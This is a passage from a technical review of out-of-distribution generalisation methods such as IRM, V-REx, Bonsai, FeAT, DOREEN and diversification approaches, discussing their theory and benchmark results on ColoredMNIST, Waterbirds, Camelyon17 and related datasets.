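In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied IRM on normally distributed data in which only the shortcut features change between environments, as ISR later assumed. If the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, IRM with a linear featuriser recovers the ideal predictor only when there are more environments than shortcut features.

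With too few training environments, IRM can select shortcut features. Suppose two shortcut features each have variance 1. For examples labelled +1, their averages are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second, and the signs flip for the label −1. Each shortcut varies between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both, so the best head gives the sum the same weight in both and the IRM constraint is satisfied. The sum classifies 98% of the training data correctly, compared with 84% for a core feature with average 1 and variance 1, so IRM selects the shortcuts. In a new environment with averages (−2, −1), the sum classifies only 2% of examples correctly. A third training environment with averages (1, 1) would prevent this, because no combination of the two shortcuts relates to the label in the same way in all three.

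Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such combinations exist whenever there are at least as many shortcut features as environments and the environments' average values of those features are linearly independent. Having more environments than shortcut features is difficult with images. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, which outnumber at most two shortcut features, and their slides may differ in far more ways than that.

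### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

When the inputs are a non-linear function of the underlying features, the network can also treat different regions of the input space differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 penalty and still fails:

1. Draw a ball around the average shortcut features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its examples.
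2. Inside the balls, output only the core features.
3. Outside the balls, output the core and shortcut features together.
4. Place the ERM head on top.

In high dimensions the balls miss very few training examples. If there are d_e shortcut features with variance 1 and each ball has radius √(εd_e), the share outside is at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The predictor therefore matches the ideal one on almost all the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. But if a test environment has averages far from those in training, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM's. Under some further conditions, a strong enough reversal of the shortcuts raises the predictor's error above roughly 97%. The same construction shows that V-REx and similar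 objectives can fail in this way too.

This proves that a bad solution exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. The construction also works only if it is possible to tell from an input whether it comes from a training environment. Shape and colour occur in the same four combinations in every ColoredMNIST environment, so the construction is impossible in an idealised version of that task where those two cues are the only inputs.

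### Invariances that the linear penalty misses

IRMv1 can fail even in that idealised task, for a different reason. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study the version in which shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. Let a be the output when shape and colour both suggest +1, and b the output when shape suggests +1 and colour −1. The outputs for the opposite inputs are −a and −b. With squared loss, the IRMv1 slope is zero when the average of f² equals the average of y·f. For an environment where colour is wrong with probability β, this condition is

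(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal for two values of β, they are equal for all values. Environments beyond the first two therefore add no constraints. The equations have four solutions. The solution a = b = 0 ignores the input, and a = b = 0.8 is the intended predictor, which uses only shape. The other two, a = 0.956 with b = 0.294 and the same values swapped, depend on colour.

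The solution with a = 0.956 has the lowest training loss, so training with an infinitely strong penalty selects it. It is slightly too confident when the cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the slope. In an environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time, its squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the intended predictor.

All three predictors follow shape when the cues disagree, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, although the theory suggests it would do worse. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original task. However, when they chose settings by the training objective alone, the selected network did worse than one that always outputs zero.

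*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the problem to the restriction to linear heads, since IRM's constraint would have excluded the extra solutions if the head were unrestricted. The restriction also matters for non-linear shortcuts. In the earlier parity example, the background is the product of three features, none of which is correlated with the label. If the background's agreement with the label differs between environments, the best unrestricted head also differs, so these features violate the full IRM constraint. The best linear head gives them zero weight in every environment, so they satisfy the linear version. IRMv1 can therefore leave the same kind of dependence in the features as LEACE does.

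Even full IRM can choose a bad predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a task with two invariant predictors, where the one with the lower training loss has the higher worst-case loss in other environments. They also take a task with three environments that both versions of IRM solve exactly, and shift the error rates by at most half a percentage point to mimic sampling noise. Only the predictor that always outputs zero then satisfies the linear constraint exactly.

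### Dependence on the starting features

The zero predictor also causes trouble during training, because an untrained network has outputs close to zero and so already has a very small penalty. In the original ColoredMNIST task with squared loss, a predictor that outputs k times the class suggested by shape has a loss that falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to the ideal value of 0.375 at k = 0.5. The penalty squares the slope k² − 0.5k, which is zero at both ends but not in between. At k = 0.25 and λ = 10,000, the penalty is 39 in each environment, so gradient descent will not follow this path to the ideal predictor.

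A smaller λ lowers the barrier but also reduces the penalty for using the shortcut. In this example, the ideal predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution only if λ is above about 87. At that value, the objective halfway along the path is about 50% higher than at the start. Paths that temporarily use colour can be less steep, so this calculation does not prove that training must fail.

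Chen and colleagues prove that if their two-layer convolutional network starts from small weights and the penalty is heavily weighted, IRMv1 training from scratch drives the penalty towards zero while the network learns almost nothing of either the core signal or the shortcut. The result holds for any number of environments.

Pretraining with ERM avoids this starting point because ERM learns both signals, though the stronger one faster. Chen and colleagues prove that once ERM has converged, the next step of IRMv1 strengthens the core signal and weakens the shortcut. But if ERM has learned the shortcut well and the core signal hardly at all, the next step weakens the core signal further. Both results assume a linear activation function and describe only a single step, so they don't establish where training ends.

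Experiments support this account. Chen and colleagues trained networks on the original ColoredMNIST task, varying the number of ERM epochs before switching to one of several invariance objectives. OOD accuracy depended heavily on the length of ERM pretraining, and when ERM had learned the core feature poorly, the final networks did no better than guessing.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods in a similar experiment, with 0 to 250 epochs of pretraining and five penalty strengths. Without pretraining, all nine failed at every strength. IRMv1 and V-REx reached only 54.0% and 53.1% OOD accuracy, which is close to chance and consistent with a network stuck near zero. With the best amount of pretraining they reached 68.9% and 69.3%, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on images without colour.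 Too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points, possibly because ERM eventually memorises the wrong labels. The researchers chose the best settings by test accuracy, so a developer without such data should expect lower scores.

They then tested whether the penalties could preserve a good solution, starting six methods from a network that had learned only shape and using the largest penalty in their search. OOD accuracy still fell as training continued, because the ordinary loss moved the network towards using colour. Penalties that were too strong for training from scratch were therefore still too weak to keep the network relying on shape. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) describes the same conflict between the IRMv1 penalty and the ERM loss. The drift may also have another cause, since the extra solutions that Kamath and colleagues found would let a network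 move towards colour while the penalty stayed small.

These results show that the features ERM learns limit invariance training as well as refitted heads. In response, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm called Bonsai to supply richer starting features, and Chen and colleagues used one called FeAT.

### How much the environments differ

An invariance objective also needs environments in which the shortcut behaves differently. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a quantity they call separation. Let μ_{e,j}(x) be the average of shortcut feature j in environment e, among examples whose core features equal x. Then

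γ² = average over x of max_j (max_e μ_{e,j}(x) − min_e μ_{e,j}(x))²

γ measures how much the most variable shortcut changes between environments when the core features stay the same. In the two nature reserves, the background of waterbird pictures averages 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, so γ = 0.2.

For a linear model with normally distributed features, Zhou and colleagues prove that no amount of data identifies the core features if the shortcuts relate to the label in the same way everywhere. A positive γ is not enough either, because one shortcut may vary while another stays fixed. Their sufficient condition requires variation in every shortcut direction, and so at least one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. When this variation is strong enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

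k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where k is the number of core dimensions, d the total number of dimensions and |E| the number of environments. If the second reserve's backgrounds matched the bird only half the time, γ would rise to 0.8 and the required sample would shrink by a factor of 16. Collecting data from a few very different places can therefore help more than collecting more data from similar ones.

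Zhou and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm may fail to recover the core direction even when the data and the variation between environments are enough in principle. They start from a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few inputs. Exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but they assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can. They copy this problem into each environment (two are enough) and add one shortcut whose strength differs between environments. Any efficient algorithm that recovered the core direction would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

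The theorem depends mostly on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with known hard problems, such as finding a planted clique in a random graph, but they do not derive it from them. The shortcut is a separate input in their construction, and deleting it would leave the original problem just as hard. The theorem is therefore more about the difficulty of finding a well-hidden core feature than of removing a shortcut.

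Their ColoredMNIST experiments use the gap between the two environments' colour error rates as a stand-in for γ:

| Gap | Training examples | OOD accuracy, ERM | OOD accuracy, IRM | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 82.0% | 83.5% | 54% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | – | – |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 88.5% | 90.0% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | – | – |
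| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 76% | 84% |

Both methods improve with more data and more varied environments. A network trained on grey images scored 82.0% with 500 examples and 93.0% with 2,000, and the gap between it and IRM shrank from 10 points to 2. In the original task a quarter of the labels are wrong, which would make a score of 93% without colour impossible, so the labels here must be much cleaner. This helps explain why ERM does so well here but scored only 27.3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

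The first row is harder to explain with the theory. When colour is equally reliable in both environments, comparing them cannot reveal which cue is the shortcut, yet IRM still raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points. At least part of its advantage must come from some other effect of the penalty.

### Resistance to memorising wrong labels

Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that wrong labels push ERM towards shortcuts, and that the penalties in IRMv1 and V-REx counteract this by making memorisation harder.

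Suppose a linear model has enough spare inputs to memorise any training example. The shortcut matches the true label with probability p, the core feature always matches it, and a share η of the labels are then flipped at random. A model based on the core feature has to memorise the flipped examples, a share η of the data. A model based on the shortcut fails on minority examples with correct labels and on majority examples with flipped ones, which together make up (1 − p)(1 − η) + pη. The difference is

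(1 − p)(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples and p = 0.95, a model that uses the core feature instead of the shortcut has 50 fewer examples to memorise when all labels are correct, but only 25 fewer when a quarter are wrong. Gradient descent favours small weights, so if the core feature takes larger weights than the shortcut, memorising fewer examples has to offset that increase. The difference in the number of memorised examples shrinks with label noise and grows with more data. In Qiao and Low's simulations, ERM classified the minority almost perfectly with clean labels and got steadily worse as they added noise.

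To explain why IRMv1 behaves differently, they write its gradient for one example as the ERM gradient times a coefficient. For an example labelled positive with output u, the coefficient is

1 + 2λu · [σ(u) + uσ(u)(1 − σ(u)) − 1],

where σ is the sigmoid function. At λ = 100 this is negative for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, so in that range training pushes the output back towards zero. A network cannot easily become confident about a mislabelled picture if it has to cross this range. It is the same kind of barrier that stops an untrained network from learning features, which suggests that the benefit and the cost of the penalty have a common source. However, the formula treats one example as if it were a whole environment. The actual penalty squares an average over many examples, so some of them can be memorised if others offset them.

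The ColoredMNIST results support the account. With almost no label noise, ERM was competitive with the invariance objectives, but as noise increased, IRMv1 and V-REx performed clearly better. In a run four times as long with 25% noise, ERM and group DRO memorised many of the wrong labels, while IRMv1 and V-REx did not. Zhou and colleagues' modest gains on cleaner labels fit this pattern. However, noise also has a more direct effect in this dataset, because at 25% it makes colour a better predictor of the label than digit shape.

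### Comparisons with ERM on natural data

Chen and colleagues compared both objectives with ERM on ColoredMNIST and on several WILDS datasets, with ERM pretraining:

| Dataset (score) | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST-025 (OOD accuracy) | 17.1% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| ColoredMNIST-01 (OOD accuracy) | 73.1% | 76.9% | 83.5% |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 55.5% | 68.8% | 69.0% |
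| Camelyon17 (average accuracy) | 74.3% | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| FMoW (worst region) | 33.6% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 28.2 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

The gains are large where colour predicts the label better than shape, and on CivilComments, where the shortcut is a known attribute and the test groups also occur in training. Group DRO, which has no invariance penalty, did equally well on CivilComments, at 69.5%, so the gain there does not depend on such a penalty. The differences are small on the three datasets that test on new hospitals, years or cameras. Camelyon17 scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, and Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx on that dataset.

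Qiao and Low tested pretrained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. In one version, each of the four groups was an environment. In the other, two environments had equal shares of the majority groups, but one had twice as many minority examples as the other. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset and environments | Wrong labels | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, four groups | 0% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
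| Waterbirds, four groups | 10% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds, two mixtures | 0% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds, two mixtures | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA, four groups | 0% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CelebA, four groups | 10% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |
| CelebA, two mixtures | 0% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| CelebA, two mixtures | 10% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |

Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx consistently outperforms ERM, and label noise does not reliably give them an advantage as it did on ColoredMNIST. ERM also used the environment labels here, because Qiao and Low weighted every environment equally in its loss. When the environments are the four groups, this balances the groups. On four other image datasets with entirely new test domains and noisy labels, IRMv1 and V-REx rarely matched ERM.

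Zhou and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to IRM. When the environments shared a strong shortcut, IRM raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 68% to 74% on Waterbirds and from 76% to 82% on CelebA, though group DRO did better, at 79% and 85%. When the shared shortcut was weak, IRM's advantage over ERM fell to 2 points on Waterbirds and 1 point on CelebA. The settings differ in both the strength of the shortcut and the variety of the environments, so they do not isolate the effect of variety.

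Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why the ColoredMNIST gains do not carry over. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and gender may be no easier to learn than hair colour. The environments may also be too similar, since the shortcut's reliability differed by less than 2 percentage points between their two mixtures, compared with 10 points in ColoredMNIST.

Zhou and colleagues recommend checking for this before using an invariance objective. They train a network by ERM, measure each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, and compute the range of those correlations for each feature. The test result is the median range over all features. On ColoredMNIST, it was 0.12 for similar environments and 0.45 for varied ones. Because the test relies on correlations, it would give zero for the three features of the parity shortcut, however much the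 background's relation to the label changed between environments.

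## Training for richer and more diverse features

An invariance objective works best when its starting features already encode the core feature well, and ERM pretraining doesn't guarantee this. Rich feature learning tries to address this in two stages. The first stage trains the featuriser to encode as many label-predicting features as possible, including shortcuts. The second stage fits a head that should rely on the features whose relationship to the label holds across environments.

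### Training in rounds on earlier mistakes

Bonsai, the algorithm Zhang and colleagues used to supply richer starting features, trains several networks in turn:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the data, and stop before it overfits.
2. Split the training set into the examples this network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network from scratch to lower whichever of its average losses on the two subsets is larger.
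4. Split the training set again by the new network's mistakes, add the two new subsets to the list, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
5. Train a final featuriser with one linear head per earlier network, where each head learns to reproduce that network's predictions.

The original ColoredMNIST task shows how the third step can uncover a new feature. Across the two training environments, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. If the first network follows colour, it classifies an example correctly only when the colour matches the label. A second network that also followed colour would be right on every example the first got right and wrong on every example it got wrong, so the larger of its losses on these two subsets would stay high. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both subsets, so the second network does better by following shape. The last step then combines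 colour and shape in one featuriser. Training of the first network must stop early, because if it memorised the examples whose colour doesn't match the label, there would be no mistakes for the second network to learn from.

When shape is the better predictor, the first network learns shape and the second learns colour. Methods that keep only the second feature therefore work only if the shortcut is the stronger predictor. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one such method, Predict then Interpolate, had an OOD accuracy of 70.9% on the original task but 51.0% on a variant with more reliable shapes. V-REx on frozen Bonsai features scored 69.9% on the original task and 84.0% on the variant.

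FeAT, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, keeps the same featuriser throughout and adds a new head in each round. In round k it minimises

max over i of loss(w_k∘Φ on Aᵢ) + λ · Σᵢ loss(wᵢ∘Φ on Rᵢ)

The augmentation sets Aᵢ contain the examples that earlier rounds misclassified, together with the full training set from the first round. The retention sets Rᵢ contain the examples that earlier rounds classified correctly. The first term trains the featuriser to learn features it lacks. The second term keeps each old head wᵢ accurate on its own examples, which preserves the features that head uses. The final head is the average of all the heads. FeAT needs less computation than Bonsai because it neither retrains whole networks from scratch nor distils them into a new one.

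Too many rounds can undo the benefit. Chen and colleagues report these results on the original ColoredMNIST task:

| Round | Training accuracy | Accuracy on retained examples | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

The accuracies suggest that the network relied on colour in round 1, shape in round 2 and colour again in round 3, probably because the experiments used a lighter version of FeAT that stores only the latest subsets and head. By round 3 the stored mistakes were those of a shape-based network, and colour gives the right label for 85% of them. The drop in accuracy on retained examples can be used to detect the problem without test data, and Chen and colleagues recommend stopping when it appears.

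### Penalising similar features

DOREEN, the method of Leng and colleagues, does not need misclassified examples. It trains two or more networks of the same architecture side by side. At each step it computes every network's ordinary loss, passes a small random sample of training data through all the networks, and records the values of each feature on that sample. The similarity of two features with recorded values a and b is

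exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

These similarities form a matrix K, whose determinant measures diversity. After training, DOREEN concatenates the networks' features, and the second stage fits a head on them.

For two features with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 for exact copies and approaches 1 as the features become dissimilar. A larger determinant therefore means more diversity. However, the paper gives the loss as

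ERM loss + α · det(K),

and minimising this with a positive α would make the features more alike. The supplement by Leng and colleagues does not correct the sign, and all the values of α it lists are positive. Since the measured diversity was higher with DOREEN than with two ordinary networks, the code presumably subtracts the determinant or its logarithm.

The kernel width σ needs careful tuning. If 512 features all had a similarity of 0.1 to one another, the determinant would be about 2 × 10⁻²², too small to influence training. A very large σ brings every similarity close to 1 and makes the calculation numerically unstable. Leng and colleagues chose σ so that the diversity term was about as large as the ordinary loss, then searched nearby values.

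They also analyse an idealised penalty that adds α to the second network's loss for each exact copy of one of the first network's features. Suppose that, before the penalty, the second network would have a loss of λ if it copied a feature and at most δ if it learned a new one. Learning the new feature then gives a lower total loss if α > δ − λ. For example, if colour matches every label and shape matches 90% of them, the logistic loss can approach zero using colour but cannot fall below 0.33 using shape alone. A penalty above 0.33 would make shape the better choice, even though the first network makes no mistakes.

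### Results on coloured digits

Leng and colleagues compared the methods by freezing the features and training a V-REx head on them. They used ColoredMNIST-025, ColoredMNIST-01 and ColoredMNIST-sp. In ColoredMNIST-sp, colour matches the label in every training example and shape matches it in 90%.

| Features | ColoredMNIST-025 | ColoredMNIST-01 | ColoredMNIST-sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.96% | 81.20% | 49.01% |
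| Bonsai | 70.31% | 82.61% | – |
| FeAT | 70.82% | 84.70% | 49.66% |
| DOREEN | 69.61% | 85.60% | 56.66% |

On ColoredMNIST-025, all three methods improve on ERM by about 4 to 5 points and come close to the 72.0% of a network trained without colour. But freezing the features puts ERM at a disadvantage. When Chen and colleagues used V-REx to train the ERM features as well as the head, accuracy reached 68.6%, so the gain over ordinary invariance training is only 1 to 2 points. Richer features also make the result less dependent on the length of pretraining. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, V-REx reached 70.3% when it started from Bonsai features and 69.3% after the best amount of ERM pretraining.

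On ColoredMNIST-sp, ERM can classify every training example correctly by colour, leaving no misclassified examples for Bonsai and FeAT to use. Bonsai could not run as a result, and FeAT scored almost the same as ERM. Leng and colleagues prove that FeAT reduces to ERM if the training loss, summed over all examples, is no larger than the threshold at which a single example counts as misclassified. No example's loss can then exceed the threshold, so the second round has the same loss function as the first, up to a constant factor. A few remaining mistakes might not help much either, since Yunis argues that a very small set of mistakes is likely to contain its own spurious correlations.

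Zhang and colleagues argue that if the first network makes no errors, its features already work perfectly in every training environment, so further rounds are unnecessary. They call this a degeneracy of invariant training. The argument is sound if the aim is to find whatever is invariant in the training data. In ColoredMNIST-sp, colour is equally reliable in both environments and more reliable than shape, so it meets every criterion for a core feature.

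For this reason, no invariance objective identified shape from the training data alone, and Leng and colleagues fitted the ColoredMNIST-sp heads with data from the test distribution. The scores therefore indicate what the features contain, not what a developer could achieve without such data. Each score is the worst accuracy over three test environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The scores are low, given that guessing gives 50% and perfect use of shape would give 90%. DOREEN's 56.66% is the best of several dozen combinations of σ and α, although even the worst reached 54.2%. DOREEN evidently encoded some information about shape that ERM and FeAT did not, but the head could make little use of it.

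Most of DOREEN's advantage comes from the penalty rather than the second network. Two networks without a penalty scored 65.4%, 82.5% and 51.5% on the three datasets. WLD-Reg, applied here as a determinant penalty within one wider network, scored 68.8%, 85.1% and 55.3%, within 1.5 points of DOREEN on each.

### Results on tumour images

On Camelyon17, where the test images come from a new hospital, Leng and colleagues evaluated the features with two training objectives and with DFR:

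| Features | V-REx | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6% | 76.1% | 95.1% |
| Bonsai | 76.4% | 72.8% | 95.2% |
| FeAT | 75.1% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| DOREEN | 78.0% | 81.7% | 96.9% |

DOREEN has the highest average in every column, but the V-REx and group DRO scores had standard deviations of about 3 to 8 points between runs, so the ranking in those columns is uncertain. The DFR scores were much more stable. Camelyon17 has no suitable balanced set for DFR, so the researchers fitted these heads on a random split of the training and test data. With access to test data, even ERM features gave 95% accuracy. Most of the gap between the DFR scores and the others must therefore come from not knowing which features will work at the new hospital. DOREEN's features seem somewhat better, since they reduced the DFR error rate by about a third.

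Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit from Bonsai in their own Camelyon17 experiments. With settings chosen on data from the training hospitals, ordinary ERM reached 66.6% accuracy (standard deviation 9.8 points between runs), while a head trained by ERM on frozen two-round Bonsai features reached 78.2% (standard deviation 2.6 points). The combined features did better than the network from either round alone, which scored 66.6% and 73.2%. Adding a third round, whose network scored 61.8%, lowered the final accuracy to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to weaker features and to the difficulty of fitting more features into a featuriser of fixed size.

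Chen and colleagues did not reproduce the gain for ERM. In their comparison, ERM scored 74.0% when it started from Bonsai features and 74.3% from ERM features. Bonsai also lowered V-REx's score on two other WILDS datasets, by 4.4 points on Amazon and 6.5 on RxRx1. FeAT was slightly better than ERM on both. DOREEN's advantage over ERM with V-REx was 1.6 points on FMoW and 1.7 on iWildCam.

### Blocking the directions of earlier networks

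Yunis also trains networks in sequence but prevents each one from using the main weight directions of its predecessors. After a network has converged, the method takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W and stores the three strongest input-side directions. It then reinitialises the network and removes the stored directions from every update:

gradient of W ← (gradient of W) · (I − VVᵀ)

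The columns of V are the stored directions. The method trains by projected gradient descent, removing these directions from the weights in the same way, and adds three more after each round.

In the first layer, the projection in effect deletes the directions in V from the image, because a weight matrix with no component along V gives the same output whether or not the image contains them. On MNIST-CIFAR, the two strongest directions of the first network were templates for the digits. Later networks used finer and finer details of the digits, and eventually began to use the photographs.

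In early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class made almost every prediction wrong, while swapping the photograph had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photograph raised the error rate above 60%, and swapping the digit produced fewer errors than random guessing would. The networks' ordinary validation error also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify.

Weaker evidence suggests that the middle layers also learned more about the photographs. A probe on the combined features of five networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late rounds, but the late-round accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points.

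The method depends on treating the weights as matrices. When Yunis flattened each gradient into one long vector before projecting it, the networks kept relying on the digits. In a space with so many dimensions, training can easily find an orthogonal vector that has the same effect.

A similar problem appeared when Yunis tried the matrix version on larger networks. In the transfer test from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, it raised the probe accuracy of a ten-network ensemble only from 0.298 to 0.304. Blocking directions also left the CKA similarity between the networks about the same as in ordinary ensembles. Yunis concludes that the networks had probably relearned similar features with orthogonal weights, for instance by rearranging them. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, one network can use the weights (1, 0) and the next (0, 1). The weights are orthogonal, but the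 two networks compute the same function.

Yunis therefore penalised similarity between the features themselves. While training a new network, the method picks an earlier one at random for each batch, passes the same images through both, and adds the average CKA over selected layers to the loss. This penalty raised the probe's accuracy to 0.357, a much larger gain than from blocking directions. Training the networks requires no environment labels or data from the new task, although the probe needs CIFAR-100 labels.

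### Language models

No comparable gain appeared in Yunis's ensembles of small language models. On articles unlike their training stories, ordinary ensembles had a cross-entropy of 7.68, where lower is better:

| Method for training later models | Cross-entropy on the articles |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds only | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Penalty on similar predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
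| More weight on tokens an earlier model got wrong | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure of | 7.65 |

The standard deviations were between 0.01 and 0.05, so no method clearly beat the ordinary ensemble. Changing how much each model contributed to the average did not help either.

The CKA penalty changed the models' internal coordinates more than their behaviour. Yunis suggests that next-word prediction uses so much of a model's capacity that changing the coordinates is easier than learning a different way to predict.

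The other methods act on outputs, so a change of coordinates cannot satisfy them. But a prediction can be different either because it uses another valid cue or because it is wrong. Many words in a text are also inherently hard to predict, and giving them more weight may take capacity away from other words without revealing a new feature.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Two related methods measure diversity on unlabelled examples from the new distribution. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT. It first trains a network by ERM, then trains a second one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled examples. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the first of two classes, the penalty for each unlabelled example is

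−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

When both networks give a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

D-BAT is motivated by a worst-case argument, which assumes that some unknown predictor is correct on both the training data and the new distribution. The first network's error on the new distribution is then its disagreement with that predictor. This error cannot exceed the network's largest disagreement there with any predictor that fits the training data, so D-BAT searches for the one that disagrees most.

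*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several heads on a shared featuriser. It pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples towards statistical independence by lowering their mutual information. A few labelled examples from the new distribution then determine which head to keep.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that D-BAT and DivDis are both sensitive to how often the shortcut gives the right label in the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best if the shortcut is always wrong there, because the true rule then disagrees with it on every example. DivDis works best if the shortcut is right half the time, because its predictions are then independent of the true labels. They prove this for a task with two inputs and find the same pattern on MNIST-CIFAR. Accuracy fell by up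 to 30 points when the unlabelled data moved away from the best case for each method. A developer may not be able to tell how close the data are to that case, because checking requires knowing both the shortcut and the true labels.

The choice of network also matters. On the image benchmarks Waterbirds and Office-Home, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could also choose the unlabelled data so that a fully connected network learned the true rule while a ResNet18 did no better than guessing, or the reverse. Training more than two different predictors brought no meaningful improvement, even on the assumption that the best one would always be picked. Diversity alone therefore does not lead to the core feature, because a predictor can differ from the shortcut in many ways, and which of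 these training finds depends on what the network learns easily.

On ColoredMNIST-025, DOREEN's diverse features were useful only with a second stage that rejected colour. An ERM head on these features had an OOD accuracy of 17.65%, compared with 69.61% for a V-REx head on the same kind of features.

Choosing one predictor from a diverse set may be too weak a selection method. Leng and colleagues also tested an earlier method that trains many heads on shared features and penalises similarity between their gradients. The best of these heads, chosen with data from the test distribution, scored 11.5% on ColoredMNIST-025, while a new V-REx head on the same features scored 65.3%. The features encoded shape, but none of the original heads relied on it enough.

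### When different shortcuts cancel out

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that diverse shortcuts can help even if nobody removes them. They give an example with three classes of animal. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Shown a brown dog on grass, the networks give these scores:

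| Class | Shape and background | Shape and fur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Camel | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two networks can both misclassify an input while their average classifies it correctly, because their shortcuts lead to different wrong classes. Lin and colleagues found many such cases in WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one.

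The theory treats each feature as a vote for a class. Suppose each of two networks has two core features and three spurious features, and they share none. In a new environment, each spurious feature independently still points to the correct class with probability 1 − p and otherwise points to one of three classes at random. One network is certain to fail when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class. The combined network has four core features, so at least five of its six spurious features must point to the same wrong class to outvote them.

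At p = 0.9, counting votes and breaking ties at random gives an average error of 13.5% for one network and 2.7% for the pair. (Lin and colleagues' formula gives 8.1% for one network, apparently because it undercounts ties, and the same 2.7% for the pair.)

Combining two networks improved accuracy on MultiColorMNIST, which has ten digit classes and 32 coloured patches that all match the label in training. At p = 0.7, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately and 78.6% together. At p = 0.9, the scores were 26.0% and 26.6% separately and 29.3% together. With only one coloured patch, combining the networks hardly helped because both had learned the same shortcut.

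The benefit depends on the shortcuts failing independently. If all six spurious features in the voting example point to the same wrong class, they outvote the four core features, just as three outvote two. ColoredMNIST is an extreme case because it has a single shortcut, colour, whose correlation with the label reverses at test time. Adding more features cannot cancel the errors colour causes, so the head has to ignore colour. In Camelyon17, a new hospital may change many small cues in different ways, which is closer to Lin and colleagues' assumptions. This could explain why an ERM head did as well as a V-REx head on Zhang and colleagues' frozen Bonsai features, although they did not test that explanation.

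Averaging also works poorly if one network is much more confident than the other, because its errors then dominate. Lin and colleagues found this problem in WiSE-FT and reduced the fine-tuned network's overconfidence by training it on softened labels and mixtures of images. Average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

### Whether the penalties detect non-linear redundancy

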